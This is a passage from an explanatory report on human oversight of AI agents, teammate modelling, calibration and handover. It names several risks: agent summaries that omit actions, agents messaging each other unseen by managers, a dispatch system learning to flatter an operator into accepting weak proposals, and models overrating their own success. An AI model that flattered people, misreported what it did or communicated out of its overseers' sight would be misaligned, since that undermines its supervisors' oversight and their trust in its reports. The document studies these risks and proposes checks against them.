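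| Level | What it shows | Rota example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title of the stage | Leave requests |
| 2 | Short summary | Read 64 requests and found nine that clash with minimum staffing |
| 3 | List of sub-steps | Opened the requests, compared them with the shifts, ranked the clashes, proposed changes |
| 4 | Detailed actions | Ranked clashes by the date of the request and marked the three latest for cancellation |
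| 5 | Full trace | Every command, message and tool output |

MUSE also marks steps that look suspicious, explains why and suggests repairs. At level 2 the supervisor might not suspect anything, but at level 4 she would learn that the agent decides by date of request, and she could object that one of the three late requests is for a funeral.

The researchers compared MUSE with raw traces and with an earlier system, DiLLS, which summarises in three layers. Fifteen people, five per group, each did two tasks with a limit of 30 minutes per task. In each task, they directed an agent to build a prediction from a data set. The MUSE and DiLLS groups each succeeded in 9 of 10 tasks, compared with 5 of 10 for the group using raw traces. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance. People using MUSE took 17 minutes per task on average, about a third less than those using raw traces. They were 9%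 faster than people using DiLLS, but that difference was not statistically significant.

They also scrolled less, 61 times per task versus 147 with raw traces, which fits the idea that they went straight to the relevant step. But the researchers measured finished work and confidence, not what people understood. Confidence was highest with MUSE, although people using DiLLS succeeded just as often, so a summary, like an explanation, can make people more confident without making them right more often.

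MUSE users resolved 2.8 warnings on average, compared with 0.8 for DiLLS users, who saw similar warnings but had to make the repairs by hand. Users mostly acted on warnings with an obvious fix, such as an instruction to test a prediction more thoroughly, and seldom on those that required judgement about what the data meant. Yet the agents' most common mistake, 56% of those recorded, was to make unchecked assumptions about how the data were organised. So a warning can direct a supervisor to the right step, but she may still be unable to tell whether that step is wrong.

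Another AI system writes the summary, and it can leave out an important step. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking summaries against the raw record of actions. For the rota agent, a simple program could count the messages it sent and the leave it cancelled, and show those totals beside the summary. If the summary lists three cancellations and the program counts five, the supervisor knows to check the record for the other two.

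### Reviewing the work when it is finished

A supervisor can wait until an agent has finished and then examine how it did the job, instead of watching it work. Wu and colleagues point out that people already tend to do this, since the developers in Dhanorkar's study watched their agents little during runs and relied more on reviewing afterwards. To help with these reviews, Wu's group built Trace2Flow, which turns the trace of a finished run into a diagram. Each box is a step, and the lines show which steps' results feed into which others. The user can open a box to see the step's inputs and outputs or run the step again.

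The same 20 people who had struggled with the chat window also reviewed tasks with the diagram available. They answered 82% of the questions about the process correctly, compared with 57% without it. They correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. The diagram seems to have helped more with some errors than with others.

| Error in the run | Correct judgements, chat only | Correct judgements, with diagram |
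|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out an instruction to save non-fiction books on a third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the existing customer reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

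The diagram helped most when the error changed its shape. Anyone who compares the diagram with the task can see that two groups of articles went to the wrong places, or that a third branch is missing. The diagram doesn't show that a town is fictional, because the agent did run the step that checks location but got the wrong answer. Similarly, the supervisor might notice if the rota agent skipped the step that checks rest periods, but if the agent ran that step with the wrong minimum rest period, she would have to open the box and know the right one to catch the error.

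People did best when they compared sources, such as the request with the output or a re-run step with the final result. They were right in 17 of 23 such sessions. Those who only looked at the output were right in 1 of 10, and the two who only looked at the diagram were both wrong. Comparing sources may not have been the cause, since more careful people may both compare more and judge better.

A larger weakness of the study is that every run contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. The results show that the diagram helps people find errors, but not whether it also makes them reject good work. That matters because the ambulance service also needs supervisors to approve good rotas. A review at the end also comes too late for anything the agent has already sent, so it suits drafts better than messages to crews.

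### Using the wait

Agents often work for a minute or two before they need a person again. Pu's interviewees felt they were wasting this time if they stayed, but they lost track of the task if they left. Seven of the 12 mentioned turning to their phones or social media.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent. It reads the agent's trace while the agent works and lists decisions that the user's request left open. For the rota, it might note that the agent has assumed paramedics can work two nights in a row. The user can ask Sidecar questions and prepare her next instruction, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work directly.

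Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without, either making short videos or building a small web tool. A typical wait for the agent lasted a little over a minute. Participants spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They reported that Sidecar made their attention less fragmented and kept them more involved in what the AI system was doing. Six noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One said that with the ordinary chat, he hadn't understood what the agent was building until he saw the finished screen.

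Their median rating of mental demand also doubled, from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Some felt caught in a loop because new suggestions arrived while they were still thinking about the previous ones. Many paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so they may have replaced one partial view with another. The researchers recorded which tab people had open and asked how involved they felt, but did not test what they knew about the agent's work. People need to stay on the page to notice a problem in time, but they may still miss it.

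The method also depends on short waits. A supervisor can usefully spend 75 seconds thinking about the agent's assumptions, but nobody should ask her to do it for six hours. For the rota, she might do better to do this for the first few minutes, when the agent makes assumptions that affect the rest of the work, and then return at agreed points.

### Asking for fewer approvals

An agent that asks permission for everything tires its supervisor, but if it never asks, it can do damage before she knows about it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest saving her attention for decisions that need judgement. Suppose the rota agent takes 300 actions, of which 280 read files or edit a private draft and 20 message crews or cancel leave. At a minute each, approving all of them would take her five hours, while approving only the 20 would take 20 minutes. She could also review related actions together. For example,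 looking at all five leave cancellations for one weekend would show her that four affect the same station.

This only works if someone has sorted the actions correctly. A change to the private draft may decide whose leave the agent later proposes to cancel, even though the change looks harmless. There are also reasons to ask besides importance. Tang's participants wanted to make financial decisions themselves, but they were also frustrated when the agent chose among several reasonable options without consulting them. One wanted the agent to present its top three choices and let him decide. The supervisor would likewise want to decide which two paramedics get Christmas off, even though the choice may make no difference to staffing.

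Even with 20 requests to review, the supervisor can start approving them out of habit. Employers could monitor how long she spends on each, but a shorter time may mean that she is tired or that she has become quicker at the job. A better test is to plant known errors. Suppose the service adds ten false cancellations to her requests over a month and she catches six. That is direct evidence that she misses some, but with only ten cases, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to almost nine in ten. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or the results may not show how well she catches real mistakes.

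Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, if managers reward slow reviews, a supervisor can leave each request open for a minute before clicking. They also propose changing the job by adding breaks, rotation and regular practice without the agent, and by avoiding productivity targets that penalise careful reading. They drew these proposals from research in other fields and did not test them on people supervising agents.

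### Seeing everything or seeing enough

People who build multi-agent systems disagree about how much of a system's workings people should see. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people building such systems at one large technology company, eight in technical roles and five in others, such as product management. Several wanted developers to see everything. One wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision, since an error could enter at that point. Others thought users would be better served by a summary of what the system does and a plain list of what it can't do.

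They also had different ideas about how to show agents working together. One suggested matching the display to the work, with a scrollable group chat for agents that converse and a diagram for agents that follow a business process. Another wanted an audit log of the information agents fetched, the tools they chose and how they interacted, so that people could reconstruct why something happened.

Naik and colleagues conclude that these needs can conflict. Detail that helps a developer find a fault may overwhelm a user, and a summary that suits the user may omit what an auditor needs. Layers like those in MUSE reduce the conflict because one record can serve several readers, but some conflict remains because someone still has to decide what appears on the top layer, which is all a busy supervisor will see.

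The catch-22 in the paper's title concerns when people ask for transparency. One interviewee said that customers first want proof that such a system works, and ask to see inside it only once they depend on it. Another said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. If they are right, organisations will tend to get the records they need only after the first serious failure. The interviewees were early adopters at a single company, so the pattern may not hold in fields such as medicine, where people have to account for decisions from the start.

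Even complete records don't help if nobody knows which ones to read. Suppose a national ambulance service runs 1,200 agents, each scheduling one team of paramedics. The agents exchange 70,000 messages and files in three days through a shared folder, but the managers believe the agents can't contact one another. The managers might first hear of a problem from paramedics sent to the wrong station, and then need days to connect it with the agents.

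If one person spent 15 seconds on each item, reading them all would take about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

Layered summaries might help, but only if they covered the folder, and managers who believe that the agents are isolated have no reason to look there. Their wrong mental model would matter more than the number of messages. A simple automatic alert at the first message between agents that should have no contact would need a person's attention once instead of 70,000 times.

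## Does an AI system need a model of its human teammates?

The National Academies asked whether an AI system works better if it has a model of its human teammates. A teammate model is an AI system's representation of a person's state, knowledge, goals or skill. Researchers often call the ability to build such a model "machine theory of mind", after the psychologists' term for people's ability to work out what others believe and want.

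A teammate model can be explicit or implicit. An explicit model contains an estimate that someone can read, such as a 72% probability that the ambulance operator knows about a closed road. An implicit model consists of patterns that a network learned in training and that make it act differently with different people. A system can also work without a teammate model by following a fixed convention, such as warning the operator whenever a route crosses a closed road.

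The table lists what a system could model and the evidence it could use.

| What the system models | Evidence | In the ambulance control room |
|---|---|---|
| Workload and attention | Sensors such as eye trackers, response times, number of open tasks | She has forty open calls and is answering more slowly, so she may be overloaded |
| Knowledge and false beliefs | What she has seen, done and said | She sends a vehicle towards a closed road, so she probably hasn't heard |
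| Goals | Her choices, and what she searches for | She has looked up three vehicles in the north, so she may be trying to restore cover there |
| Skill | Speed, errors, and past results on each kind of task | She handles silent calls well, so the system passes them to her |

Each of these inferences could be wrong, because the same behaviour can have several causes. An operator who answers slowly may be overloaded, or she may be checking the proposals more carefully.

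### One inference, step by step

Suppose that the police close the river bridge at 21:30 and a notice appears on the traffic screen. The dispatch system has a log of the screens the operator opens. Crews sometimes radio in such news, so the system starts with a 30% probability that she knows. At 21:35 she opens the traffic screen for eight seconds. If people who look for that long notice a new closure 60% of the time, the probability rises to:

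0.30 + (0.70 × 0.60) = 0.72

The system now has to decide whether to tell her. Suppose an interruption takes 10 seconds of her time, sending a vehicle to the closed bridge delays a patient's care by 240 seconds, and the system counts both kinds of second equally. There are no open calls across the river, so the chance that the closure will matter in the next few minutes is only 5%. The expected delay from staying silent is 0.28 × 0.05 × 240, or about 3 seconds. That is less than the 10 seconds an interruption would take, so the system doesn't tell her.

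At 21:41 an urgent call comes in from across the river, and she sends vehicle 7 over the bridge. Suppose that an operator who knew about the closure would do this 5% of the time, perhaps because the police sometimes let ambulances through, and that one who didn't know would do it 50% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she knows:

(0.72 × 0.05) / (0.72 × 0.05 + 0.28 × 0.50) = 0.20

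The expected delay from staying silent is now 0.80 × 240, or about 190 seconds, so the system should tell her immediately.

Robotics researchers have built similar steps into robots. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) corrects a person's false belief only when that belief gets in the way of the task, for example when he can't find an apple because he is looking in the wrong place. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot estimates where a person thinks objects are and compares this with its own map. A language model then picks out the mistakes that matter for the person's task.

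But the fixed convention of warning her whenever a route crosses a closed road would also have warned her about the bridge at 21:41, without estimating anything about her. With these figures, an estimate of what she knew would change that decision only if the system were more than 96% sure that she knew about the closure. A teammate model is more useful when interrupting her does nearly as much harm as a mistake, or when there is too much to tell her and the system has to choose what to say.

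### How well can a program infer what people believe?

The bridge example assumes that the system has the right probabilities. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, tested a similar inference on real people. Teams of three searched a collapsed office building in Minecraft and could leave numbered markers to show which rooms held victims. One player in each team had a legend that swapped the meanings of markers 1 and 2, and nobody told the players that their legends might differ.

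The researchers' program had to work out which player had the swapped legend, using what came into each player's view and which markers each player put down. If a player saw a victim and then placed the marker that meant "no victim here" to the others, that player probably had the swapped legend.

The program identified the right player in 65% of 52 missions, compared with 33% for guessing, but in only 41% of 12 further missions. Soares and colleagues describe its results as comparable to human judgement, but the human observers who watched those 12 missions did no better than chance. The program did badly when players rarely used markers or gave them a meaning of their own, such as rubble to clear. Its design also assumed that players notice every victim on their screens, which is like assuming that the operator reads everything on the traffic screen. The researchers had also built in the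 fact that exactly one player had the swapped legend, whereas the designers of a dispatch system would not know in advance how many people would be mistaken, or about what.

Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, used a program to infer people's beliefs from their conversation. In their experiment, 145 people in teams of five tried to solve an art theft. Each person had one clue that everyone shared and one private clue, and the teams had five minutes to pool their clues by chat. For each person, the program estimated what that person believed and what each of their chat partners believed. If the two differed, it could look for the message that would bring the partner's belief closest to the person's.

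People named the right culprit 66.2% of the time, and the program did so 77.2% of the time using the same messages. People did worse when they had more chat partners, while the program did better. In a simulation, sending each partner one well-chosen message raised the program's accuracy to 82.1%, compared with 79.0% for random messages.

Choosing messages according to who believed what therefore added about three percentage points. Most of the program's advantage over people came from combining the clues better. The researchers inserted the extra messages into recorded chats and recalculated the program's answers, so nobody received them. They had also coded the original messages by hand, from "strong no" to "strong yes", and a live system would have to do this coding itself.

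### The DARPA advisers

The Minecraft experiment was part of Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to *Multi-Timescale Modeling of Human Behavior* (2022), the programme aimed to develop AI teammates that infer people's mental states, predict what they will need and intervene in a socially aware way. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes four studies in which teams of three people had either one AI adviser, which sent advice by chat, or none.

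In the third study, described in *TRIBE* (2026), each team of an engineer, a medic and a transporter carried out two 17-minute rescue missions. Some teams had an AI adviser built by one of several research groups, some had a human adviser and some had none. According to *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), the AI advisers gave advice to improve the team's motivation and coordination as well as its score.

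This design can show whether an adviser helps, but not whether it helps because it models the team. A reminder to agree on a plan might help any team, whatever the adviser has inferred about them. In Westby and Riedl's simulation, even random messages raised the score by almost two points. To isolate the effect of modeling the team, researchers would need another group whose adviser sends similar advice at fixed times.

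### Automation that adapts to workload

Adaptive automation estimates a person's workload, takes over more of her work when she seems overloaded, and returns it when she doesn't. On a quiet night the operator would choose vehicles herself and stay in practice, and on a busy one the system would assign vehicles to the less urgent calls. If this worked, it would reduce the loss of skill and awareness that Bainbridge described.

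Adaptive automation depends on detecting overload accurately. Suppose the operator is overloaded in 10 of every 100 ten-minute periods, and the detector flags 80% of those periods but also 20% of the others. The system will switch to a higher level of automation 26 times, and the operator will be coping in 18 of those cases. Each unnecessary switch takes away decisions that were keeping her aware of the situation, and she has to notice when the system hands them back.

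Reducing an operator's workload may not restore her awareness, since Endsley, Dixon and colleagues found that the two are not linked in everyone. A simpler arrangement is for the system to take over non-urgent calls whenever more than 30 are open. That rule will sometimes help an operator who is coping or fail to help one who isn't, but she can predict exactly when it will apply. She could also decide herself when to hand work over, although an overloaded person may be slow to do so.

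### What language models do with their inferences

Language models can infer a person's beliefs from ordinary conversation, without needing a probability for every screen. But *BASIS* (2026) points out that a model can infer a belief correctly and still not act on it. In its example, a user sees an error message, wrongly thinks a software package is missing, and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. An agent that only does what the user asks will not solve the problem.

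*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compared language-model agents with and without a theory-of-mind component as they worked with people in real time. The component made no significant difference to a team's best score. In one group the average was 165.0 with it and 163.8 without, and in another 168.5 with it and 175.6 without. Scores varied a lot, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) similarly found that, in teams made up only of AI agents, prompts about theory of mind did not change how work moved between teams.

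Language models may also be too quick to help. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared how often and when language models and people stepped in to help a student with brain teasers. The models intervened 94% of the time, about a quarter of the way through, while people intervened 74% of the time, about three quarters of the way through. A student who gets help that early has less chance to find the answer alone, though people's timing is not necessarily best. When the models had the full context, they waited longer and became more selective. An ambulance operator's assistant could likewise interrupt her less if it had better information about what she was doing, although this would mean monitoring her more closely.

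### Learning to cooperate without data about people

An AI system might also work well with people without modelling any of them individually. Much of the research on this uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, and deliver the soup to earn points that they share.

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that self-play suits competition better than cooperation, because an opponent's mistake helps the agent but a partner's unexpected move can ruin its plan. In their example, an agent chooses an option worth 8 points if its partner makes the best move, but the partner makes a different move and the pair gets only 1 point.

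Researchers recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game in five kitchens, trained a program to copy their moves, and then trained an agent with that program as its partner. In games with 60 real people, this agent scored higher in three kitchens than agents that had trained only with other AI agents, and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The agents trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, had rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one.

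The copied human modeled people in general, with no estimate of what a particular partner knew or wanted, and the agent played with it only in training. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the copy helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but proposed training a single agent across many kitchens, which might make self-play work better.

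Later results support the idea that variety matters more than human data. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 partners separately by self-play and saved each one before training, partway through and at the end. They then trained an agent with all of these versions. The 32 partners had different habits, and the early versions stood in for beginners. In games with 114 people, the agent scored higher than one trained on copied human play, and people preferred it. Including the unfinished versions more than doubled the agent's score in tests with a program that imitated people, from 4.7 soups per game to 10.6.

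*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes an experiment much like the one Carroll's group had proposed. It found that agents trained by self-play across many kitchens could cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including people.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens, and had the agent predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. In two kitchens new to the agent, it scored higher than five earlier kinds of agent when paired with 73 people. People also rated it the most adaptable.

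To predict what will happen in the kitchen, the agent has to anticipate its partner's moves, and it seems to have learned an implicit model of the partner by doing so. From the agent's internal state, the researchers could tell better than chance whether an AI partner was an early, middle or late version. When the partners were people, the same readings loosely matched how much experience they said they had. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained and in the other pot when its partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would get started. These results are evidence that developers don't have to supply a model of people, but they don't show that an agent can work without one.

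The game also leaves out the problem in the bridge example. As Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2*, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither has information the other lacks. They argue that most failures with new partners happen because an agent ends up in situations it has never practised. They trained agents by self-play but started the practice games from situations that had come up between mismatched partners. In one kitchen, when agents that had trained separately played together, their average score rose from 59 to 140. In another, the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners fell only from 118 points to 71, so their claim about most failures may be too strong. Their new version of the game hides some information from the players, and existing methods did badly when partners had to work out a way of communicating as they played.

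### Costs of modelling people

An AI system that adapts to its operator is harder for her to predict. If the dispatch system handles the same call differently because it estimates that she is tired, she has to keep track of that estimate as well as the call. A system that doesn't adapt at least lets her learn its behavior and adapt to it. In a study by Carroll and colleagues, people learned that a self-play agent always left a pot by the same route, and they kept out of its way. Designers could reduce the problem by letting the estimate affect only what the system tells her, while it assigns vehicles by the same rules every night. They could also show her the estimate and let her correct it.

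If the system wrongly concludes that she knows about the bridge, it withholds a warning she needs. If it wrongly concludes that she doesn't, she gets another unnecessary warning and may start to ignore them. Because withholding a needed warning is usually worse, a system could use its estimates of what she knows to decide when and how prominently to warn her, but never to hide a closure from the screen.

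Surveillance is a more serious objection, because a system that estimates what she knows needs a record of what she looks at. Her employer might use that record to judge or discipline her. If she suspects this, she may open the traffic screen just to look attentive, which makes the system's estimates worse. The service could delete the estimates after each shift and keep them from managers, but she would have to trust it to do so. Strouse and colleagues list privacy among the reasons to train agents without human data. Such training protects the people who would have supplied the data, but not necessarily the people who work with the finished agent. Zhang's agent trained only with AI partners, but researchers could still read estimates of people's skill from it.

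A model of what people know and want can also help a system to persuade or flatter them. Suppose the dispatch system learns that the dispatcher accepts almost any proposal late in a shift, or accepts more when the message praises her last decision. If its developers train it to increase the share of proposals she accepts, it could start to send weak proposals late in her shift or add praise to them, even though nobody intended this. Rewarding faster arrivals instead would help, but the system could still learn to flatter her so that she accepts good proposals quickly. The service could test for this by comparing how many bad proposals she accepts when the system can use its model of her and when it can't.

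### When an explicit model is worth having

A fixed convention is enough when there are few things to tell the operator and missing one would have serious consequences, as when a route crosses a closed bridge. Varied training may be enough when both partners can see the whole situation and mainly need to coordinate their movements, as in Overcooked. But the implicit model this training produces is hard to check, so it is a poor basis for deciding what not to tell someone.

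The case for an explicit model is strongest when people know different things and can't absorb everything the system could tell them. Suppose a control room operator receives 60 notices an hour. If the system took 10 seconds to read each one aloud, that would take 10 minutes of every hour, so a system that could pick the five that matter and that she has missed would save her a lot of time. Because an explicit estimate of what she knows can be read, she or an auditor could also find out why the system didn't mention the other 55.

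None of these experiments tested that case with trained operators in live work. Soares and colleagues inferred beliefs but did not intervene, Westby and Riedl simulated their messages, and the people who played Overcooked were online volunteers in short games. None of the experiments followed people for months, as an operator's knowledge and habits changed and she learned how the system responds to her. An ambulance service could compare three versions of the system in its simulator. The first would warn operators by a fixed rule, the second would use estimates of what they know, and the third would send as many warnings as the second but at random. The service could count the closures that operators missed and the warnings they didn't need.

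## Does an AI system need awareness of its own limits?

To notice that it is about to misjudge a call, the dispatch system needs functional self-awareness, the ability to track its own performance, state and limits. A model of the operator doesn't help with this. The National Academies compare functional self-awareness to that of a person who realises that she is exhausted or untrained for a task and can pass it to a colleague. An AI system that tracks its own limits accurately could call in a person or attach a reliable confidence figure to its output.

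Functional self-awareness has several parts, and a system can have some without the others:

- Knowing its confidence, for example that its urgency rating for a particular call is about 60% likely to be right.
- Recognising unfamiliar inputs, such as a call about a chemical leak when its training data included none.
- Tracking its own faults and progress, for example that its traffic data stopped arriving ten minutes ago, or that it has read 40 of 64 leave requests.
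- Predicting success before it starts, such as whether it can fill the August rota without cancelling anyone's leave.

An AI system doesn't need to be aware of some of its limits. If the system handles silent calls badly, the ambulance service can write a rule that sends every silent call to the operator. Awareness of a limit is useful when nobody can write such a rule beforehand, which is often the case with learned systems because their competence is uneven.

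### Confidence and calibration

A well-calibrated system is right on about 90% of the cases where it shows 90% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers often sort the cases into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |confidence − accuracy|

The sum runs over the groups. For each group, *n* is the number of cases in it, confidence is the average confidence figure shown, and accuracy is the share of cases the system got right. *N* is the total number of cases. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better on both measures.

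A system can have a calibration error of zero and still be little help, because it may show the same confidence for every decision. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

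The table compares three dispatch systems that are each right on 80 of 100 calls.

| Confidence shown | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every call | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 80% on every call | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 93% on 60 calls (56 right), 60% on the other 40 (24 right) | About 0 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

A developer who has the first system's past results can turn it into the second by replacing every 90% with 80%. This recalibration works only while new calls resemble the old ones. It also can't produce the third system, which needs information about which individual calls are hard.

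### Unfamiliar inputs

An AI system's confidence figure covers only the possibilities its developers built it to consider. A classifier that sorts calls into urgent and not urgent has to divide 100% between the two, so it will produce a figure even for a call in a language that was not in its training data, and that figure may be high.

Detecting unfamiliar calls takes a separate check. One approach is to convert each call into a list of numbers, measure its distance from the nearest calls in the training data, and flag it if that distance exceeds that of 99% of ordinary calls. This would falsely flag about 1% of ordinary calls, or about 20 a day for a service that handles 2,000. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the service would miss more unfamiliar calls.

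Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect guide to error. A caller who describes a stroke as feeling drunk sounds like many callers in the training data who really were drunk, so the check may not flag the call. A call from a hot-air balloon is unfamiliar, but the system may handle it well.

Language models can state their confidence in words. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that such a statement is only more generated text, and that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often it is right. It also cites evidence that models' self-assessments become less informative when the data change. If that evidence holds up, stated confidence is less reliable in changed conditions, when an operator most needs it. The paper argues for a rival kind of model, so it isn't a neutral source.

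### When to hand over

Suppose the dispatch system makes 100 decisions, shows 90% confidence in each, and gets 80 right. The operator would get 85 of them right, so the system should hand these decisions to her. But if it compares its 90% confidence with her 85% accuracy, it will keep them.

Now suppose she has lost track of the city and would be right on only 75. The system should keep the decisions, because handing them over would mean five more wrong decisions. Its overconfidence does no harm here, since an accurate 80% would lead to the same choice. The right choice differs between the two cases only because the operator's knowledge of the city does. An ambulance service that improves the system's calibration without checking what the operator knows could pass more calls to someone less able to handle them than the system is.

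A system that can rank its decisions by confidence can hand over only those with the lowest confidence. The third system in the table could keep the 60 calls with high confidence and pass the other 40 to the operator. If she is right on 85% of those, she gets 34 right, and together they get 90 right, which is better than either would do alone. Even if she is right on only 75%, they get 86. The gain shrinks if the calls that are hard for the system are also hard for her, for example because the caller's address is garbled.

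Researchers call this problem learning to defer. Typically, the developer takes past cases that both the system and a person have answered, and trains the system to predict whose answer is more likely to be right on a new case. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that existing methods assume the person's accuracy never changes. Their method lowers the person's expected accuracy as her workload accumulates, following fatigue curves from psychology. It outperformed existing methods on several data sets, whatever share of the cases the AI system handled.

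An operator's accuracy can change for reasons other than fatigue. If the service trained its handover rule on decisions she made while dispatching by hand, the rule would probably overestimate her accuracy after she had spent a few months approving proposals, because she would understand less of what was happening in the city. The service would need to keep measuring her accuracy under the arrangement it actually uses.

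### Taking over takes time

Even an operator who would make better decisions needs time to take over. Researchers have studied this most closely in partly automated cars. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* gives a widely accepted definition of takeover time as the time from the car's takeover request until the driver starts driving manually.

The car has to recognise its limit early enough for the driver to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* cites an average driver reaction time of about 2.72 seconds. In its road tests, two cars left their lanes in some situations they could not handle. Both cars correctly asked the driver to take over, but too late to be of practical use, with one asking an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before.

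In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues compared the average takeover times in 129 studies. They found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or doing something else that required looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

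Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may need much longer than average to take over, and that collisions come from these outliers. They also noted that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites earlier work in which some interfaces made drivers react faster but act worse. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the most important to takeover success of the driver abilities tested, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

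A driver can see the road by looking up, but an ambulance operator has to work out which crews are committed and which areas lack cover. This may take minutes, so the system has to predict its limits as well as notice them. If it copes badly with crowds, it should hand over the area around a stadium before the match ends, rather than after the calls have built up.

### Can language models predict their own success?

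On short questions, the best language models report fairly accurately when they are guessing. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

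Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so the best models did better partly because they knew more answers. One human tester is too few to show how people in general would do.

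Models do much worse at judging long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked another instance of the same model to review each solution and estimate the chance that it worked. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on harder work. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chances on each. After an audit, 87 of the conjectures counted.

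| Model | Tasks | Average prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 100 programming tasks | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The same | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The last row probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence. If its estimates contain random errors, the problems it rated highly will include many that it overrated. The estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the size of that advantage is very uncertain. But a mathematician with limited time would do better to start with those 17, as long as she expected to fail on most of them.

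Models also learn little about their chances of success from working on a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chances after every step of nearly 500 programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, but by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. In both studies, a supervisor who watched the models' confidence for signs of trouble would have learned very little.

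Overconfidence matters because models act on it. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models had an even chance of being able to do each job. They chose sensibly given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After several failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and earned much more. This was mainly because they declined more work, as they hardly improved at identifying which jobs they could do.

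The same reasoning applies to asking for clarification. Suppose the supervisor tells the rota agent to "sort out the leave clashes", and there is an 80% chance that she wants it to cancel leave and a 20% chance that she wants only a list. Answering a question takes her a minute, and undoing wrong cancellations takes two hours. Going ahead would waste an expected 24 minutes (0.20 × 120), so the agent should ask. If it is 99.5% sure of its reading, the expected waste is about 36 seconds, and it will go ahead. An agent that overrates its understanding will ask too rarely, even if it compares these times correctly.

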